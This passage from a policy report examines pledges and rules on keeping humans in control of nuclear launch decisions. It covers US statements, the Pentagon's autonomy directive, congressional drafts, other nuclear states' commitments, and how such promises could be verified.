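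The section is weaker than a ban because it declares a policy and uses the word "should". It applies only to carrying out the president's decision, not to the advice that led to that decision. It also refers only to artificial intelligence, so a lawyer could argue that it does not cover missiles wired to a radiation sensor with a few hand-written rules.

The Trump administration renewed the promise in May 2026, in a report to the review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The report commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" to begin or end nuclear use. The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France), and its members meet every few years to discuss how well they are keeping to it.

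The new wording omits "all actions critical". This may strengthen the promise, since officials can no longer avoid it by classing an action as uncritical. But it may also weaken the promise, because having a single person somewhere in the process of informing the president might now be enough to satisfy it.

A month later the White House issued NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum on artificial intelligence in national security, which revoked a 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". That guidance had forbidden government agencies to use AI to remove a human from the loop for actions critical to informing and executing a president's nuclear decisions. Revoking it ended the internal ban but left the public promise in place. The ban's removal was probably a side effect, because NSPM-11 replaced the whole earlier policy and does not mention nuclear weapons. NSPM-11 also ordered a classified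 annex, which could contain a new version of the ban, but outsiders cannot know whether it does.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomy

The Pentagon's rules for weapons in general are more detailed than any of these promises. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* states that the directive is meant to minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't define "appropriate", so its effect depends on the testing and reviews that come with it.

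Under the 2023 version, the Department of Defense requires evidence that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator before continuing. Engineers must also test later software changes to check that the changes have not weakened critical safety features.

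Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and has passed a legal review. A weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, targets or operating conditions differ substantially from those already approved.

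Weapons exempt from the senior review include semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver does not remove the requirement for human judgment.

#### How the directive applies to nuclear weapons

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, except for listed categories such as cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions and mines. Read literally, it applies to nuclear weapons, because they are not among the exceptions. An American version of Poseidon that selected its own target harbour would therefore need both reviews.

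The torpedo would have great difficulty passing review. Reviewers must check that the testing is rigorous enough for "the potential consequences of an unintended engagement". For a nuclear weapon, that could mean millions of realistic trials. The torpedo would also need a way to break off an attack or consult an operator, and it could do neither reliably while out of contact.

Launch software fits the directive much less well. The directive covers only weapon systems, and officials might class a program in a command centre as communications equipment. Even if they counted it as part of a weapon, they might call the weapon semi-autonomous because officers had selected its targets, which would exempt it from the senior review. On this reading, automated retaliation could receive less scrutiny than a drone that searches for enemy radars.

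Pentagon lawyers would probably not rely on that argument for something so dangerous. The separate safety rules for nuclear weapons and the public promise to keep a human in the loop would also be obstacles. But one sentence in a revised directive could remove the doubt, by stating that the directive covers software able to issue or release a nuclear launch order.

### The 2026 revision

The White House ordered such a revision on 5 June 2026. NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. The memorandum is meant to speed up the adoption of AI, partly by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

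"Controllability" means "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and correct it when necessary. A person on the loop could meet this standard by watching the system and stepping in, without approving any action in advance. No one can correct the outcome after a nuclear missile is launched. The memorandum defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals", which would support an argument that software cannot hold command authority.

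A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that he doubted 90 days allowed enough analysis. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops, allies or civilians, and that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident so that the host country would expel American forces. He asked for answers within two weeks. None of his questions concerned nuclear weapons, which is typical of the debate over the directive.

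The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. It may have missed the deadline or withheld the new text. The 2023 version is therefore still the best public guide to the rules, although it may no longer be accurate.

### The targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the armed forces approved a new edition of their doctrine on joint targeting, the procedures for deciding what to fire at. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it. Bloomberg News reviewed a copy and reported that a new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter contrasts these with current systems, in which a human initiates the action. In this report's terms, people would move from being in the loop to being on the loop.

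One passage of the doctrine goes further, suggesting that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". But elsewhere the doctrine warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas, and calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide any. An appendix advises that automation "is not a replacement for human thinking", and commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of armed conflict.

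A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is consistent with the doctrine, because the official was describing present practice and the chapter forecasts a possible future. The chapter doesn't authorise anyone to field such a system, but it shows that military planners expect human approval of each action to become less common.

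Bloomberg's account does not mention nuclear weapons or suggest that the forecast applies to them. The doctrine could still affect nuclear decisions indirectly. If software started conventional attacks in a war with a nuclear-armed state, it might strike a radar or command post that the enemy also used for its nuclear forces. The American president would still control American nuclear weapons, but the enemy might fear that a nuclear attack was beginning.

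### Proposed laws in Congress

The US Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027 would prohibit the use of AI and autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Members of both parties had sought a similar ban in 2023.

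Unlike section 1638, the committee's draft is an outright prohibition, and it covers autonomy as well as AI, so it could apply to a simple sensor rule. Of the three choices that define an autonomous nuclear weapon, the draft covers launching and detonating but not selecting a target. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a ban on letting software select nuclear targets in a separate bill eight days before the committee finished its draft.

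The draft would also write the Pentagon's existing review process into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer abolish it by rewriting a directive. It would require autonomous weapons in general to let people intervene and take manual control, and to keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one place. The department's office for operational testing would do much of the checking, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

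Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House plan for guidelines on AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force. The guidelines would cover software for planning operations and choosing targets and weapons. A summary from the House Armed Services Committee also lists a section on updating policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems. Together, the House and Senate approaches would ban software from making launch decisions and place some control on programs that advise people, although guidelines are much weaker than a ban.

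None of this was law in late 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's November briefing, reports that the House passed its bill 216 to 212 on 22 July. A vote to open debate on the Senate bill had failed on 14 July, and the Senate had not returned to it. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise. Its contents were apparently still in dispute in early December, since Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported doubts about congressional support for a proposed autonomous-warfare command.

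If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire. But the ban could soon return. The Democrats won control of the Senate in November, and the likely new chair of its armed services committee, Jack Reed, co-wrote the bill on which the committee based its text.

### What other nuclear-armed states have promised

Statements by the other nuclear-armed states are shorter, and most are purely political. The table gives their key wording, as the Arms Control Association quotes it.

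| Who made the statement | Where and when | Key words |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" |
| United States, Britain and France | Paper for the NPT review conference, August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| United States and China | Meeting of Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
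| China | Arms control white paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" |
| India | Speech to the Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" |
| Russia | Report to the NPT review conference, 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" (unofficial translation) |
| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution on military AI | human control over nuclear use is "a principle Pakistan supports" |

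France referred to the joint paper again in its report to the 2026 review conference. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan also endorsed very similar language in the "Blueprint for Action", the outcome of a 2024 summit in South Korea on the military use of AI. The Arms Control Association does not record an endorsement by Russia, China or India.

The sentence China agreed on with Biden covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The sentence in its white paper covers entire weapon systems and says that humans should take "ultimate responsibility", but it does not mention nuclear weapons. A commander can also be responsible for what a machine does without having approved it.

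Russia's wording is looser than the American promise because human judgment can play a decisive role without being the only factor, and the Russian report does not specify at which steps people must act. The report mentions strict oversight by the highest military and political leaders. Such oversight is hard to reconcile with descriptions of Perimeter, in which launch authority passes to a duty officer because those leaders are dead.

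In its reply to a 2024 UN resolution on military AI, Russia called human control an important constraint and said the human decision-maker is responsible for any use of force. But it objected to putting terms such as "meaningful human control", "predictability", "reliability" and "explainability" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them.

Russia has a point that "meaningful control" is vague, because a state could claim that almost any arrangement provides it. But defining the terms would be more sensible, and "decisive role" in Russia's own report is at least as vague. Russia's position lets each government decide for itself what human control requires.

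Pakistan, by contrast, used the phrase "meaningful human control" with approval. It praised a promise that other countries have made and urged "all nuclear-weapon states" to endorse it. In the NPT, "nuclear-weapon states" means only the five recognised states, which don't include Pakistan. Pakistan may have meant to include itself, but the sentence doesn't clearly commit it to anything. India's statement is more direct, although it gives no details.

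The Arms Control Association's survey does not cover Israel or North Korea. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it could hardly explain how it controls them. North Korea is more worrying because a 2022 law provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command system. "Automatic" may mean that officers have standing orders to fire, not that a computer launches the missiles. The ambiguity could deter an attack on the leadership, so North Korea has little reason to clear it up.

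In late 2025, a large majority of states in the UN General Assembly supported a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications, but the United States and Russia voted against it. The resolution is not legally binding. A government may oppose a resolution because it objects to particular wording or prefers to negotiate elsewhere, so these votes do not prove that either country rejects human control. They do suggest that the two countries with the most nuclear weapons would rather make their own promises than accept a text written largely by others.

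### What the promises leave open

The promises would permit different systems, even though they sound similar. The table shows how four American texts apply to four possible arrangements. The entries are reasonable readings, but a government's lawyers might read the texts differently.

| Arrangement | 2022 posture review: "informing and executing" | Section 1638: "execution" | Biden–Xi: "the decision to use" | Senate draft: "launch or detonation" |
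|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software ranks the options and the president chooses | Allowed if people check the ranking | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The president orders a strike and software chooses the targets | Probably not allowed | Unclear | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Sensors detect an explosion and software passes launch authority to a duty officer | Probably not allowed | Unclear | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
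| The president chooses responses in advance, and AI later detects an attack and launches | Not allowed | Against the policy | Arguable | Probably prohibited |

The last row describes the automatic mode in Lowther and McGiffin's proposal for an American dead hand. In their view, the president would already have made the decision. A government that agreed could claim to have kept human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", even though no person would be involved when the weapons were launched. The posture review rules this out more clearly because it also requires people to take part in informing and executing the decision.

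#### Which actions are critical

The 2022 texts depend on the word "critical", but the Arms Control Association reports that states have not agreed on any definitions or guidelines for using AI in nuclear operations. Turning a launch key is clearly critical, unlike predicting when a battery will fail. Missile warning is harder to classify. In 2020, the head of US Northern Command proposed keeping people only on the loop for missile detection. This would break the promise the United States made in 2022 if detection is critical to informing the president, but not if only the later assessment is.

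The promises to keep a human in the loop also do not specify how much time or information that person must have during planning. Officers could satisfy them by approving, in one afternoon, a list of thousands of targets that software had picked years before a war.

#### Whether advice counts

A president who follows a program's recommendation without questioning it still makes the decision, which would satisfy both the Biden–Xi statement and India's promise. Johnson's fictional war over Taiwan could therefore happen without either government breaking its commitment.

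The American, British and French promises are better on this point because they cover "informing". But an analyst who forwarded a program's assessment to the president would technically be a human in the loop. Automation bias could make the analyst's check almost worthless, especially if the analyst saw only the conclusion. To cover advice properly, a promise would have to specify what people can see, for example by guaranteeing them access to sensor data that the program has not processed.

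#### Which human

Most of the statements refer to human control without specifying who would exercise it. Britain's is the exception, because "political control" implies a member of the government rather than an officer. But if an attack killed the government, a submarine commander would act on the prime minister's letter of last resort.

Several of the promises would also let software determine when the leaders were dead and a duty officer should take over. If the software was wrong, the officer might get the power to start a nuclear war while the leaders were still alive.

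#### How anyone could check

Arms control treaties usually limit things that inspectors can count, such as missiles and bombers. Counting cannot show whether launch software is set to automatic or manual, because both modes can run on the same computers, with the same missiles and crews. An inspector who found the system in manual mode one day would not know whether it was still in that mode the next.

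Inspectors who read the program would also have to confirm that it was the one in use and that no launch command could reach the missiles another way. No nuclear-armed state is likely to let a rival study its launch system so closely, because the rival might find a way to disable it. Decades later, outsiders still don't know how much freedom Perimeter's crew had.

Physical barriers would be somewhat easier to check. A state could show visitors that a launch requires two officers to turn keys in separate places, without revealing any code. This would be useful evidence, but it would not rule out a hidden bypass. Governments could also exchange written descriptions of what their officers must do at each step, which intelligence agencies could compare with what they observe in military exercises.

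A government can check its own forces far more thoroughly. American officials with the right clearances could examine the software, interview crews and review records of near misses, which is one reason the Senate committee's reporting requirements could matter. Other countries would still have to trust the results. According to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear-armed states are not actively discussing how to implement or enforce the principle.

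### The value of a general promise

Supporters can argue that a general promise is achievable. Seven nuclear-armed states, several of them bitter rivals, have accepted some version of human control, probably in part because the wording is loose. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended such a promise in January 2021, urging key states to affirm that "only human beings can authorize" nuclear use. By 2026, all five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states had made some commitment to the principle. The Arms Control Association considers these commitments meaningful first steps.

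A promise can also have practical effects without inspections. An officer who objects to a risky program can point to it, and a legislator can cite it when drafting a law. A leader who wanted to frighten an opponent by announcing an automatic launch system would first have to admit to breaking a public promise. That might not stop a leader who was losing a war, but it could discourage one who was only considering a bluff.

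Critics such as Saltini and Pan answer that a loose promise may do harm by making people think the problem is solved. A government could keep its promise and still increase the risk of an accidental launch, for example by feeding all its sensor data into one program whose conclusions officers rarely question. The Arms Control Association also cites growing research on dangers that existing commitments don't fully address.

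The promises also mostly require governments to give up something they do not currently want. Shanahan saw no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear-armed state intended to hand its nuclear decisions to AI. The promises would be tested if a state began to fear that a first strike could destroy its forces or its leaders. It would then have a strong reason to automate, and it could easily abandon or reinterpret a political statement.

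These criticisms make a stronger case for a more specific promise than for no promise. A general statement at least rules out a machine that starts a nuclear war with no person involved, and nobody has shown that the existing statements have made any government less careful. Saltini and Pan's alternative, an agreed limit on the risk of accidental launch, would address more of the danger, but states could not measure that risk precisely or check each other's figures.

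The United States, Britain and France could make their existing promise more useful by publishing a list of the actions they consider critical. The list might include confirming an attack from separate sensor data, choosing to strike, approving the targets, sending the order and turning the launch keys. Other states could then see which steps were missing, and a later government that wanted to automate a listed action would have to remove it from the list or knowingly break the promise. The list would not reveal how any program worked or prove that a government was keeping its word.
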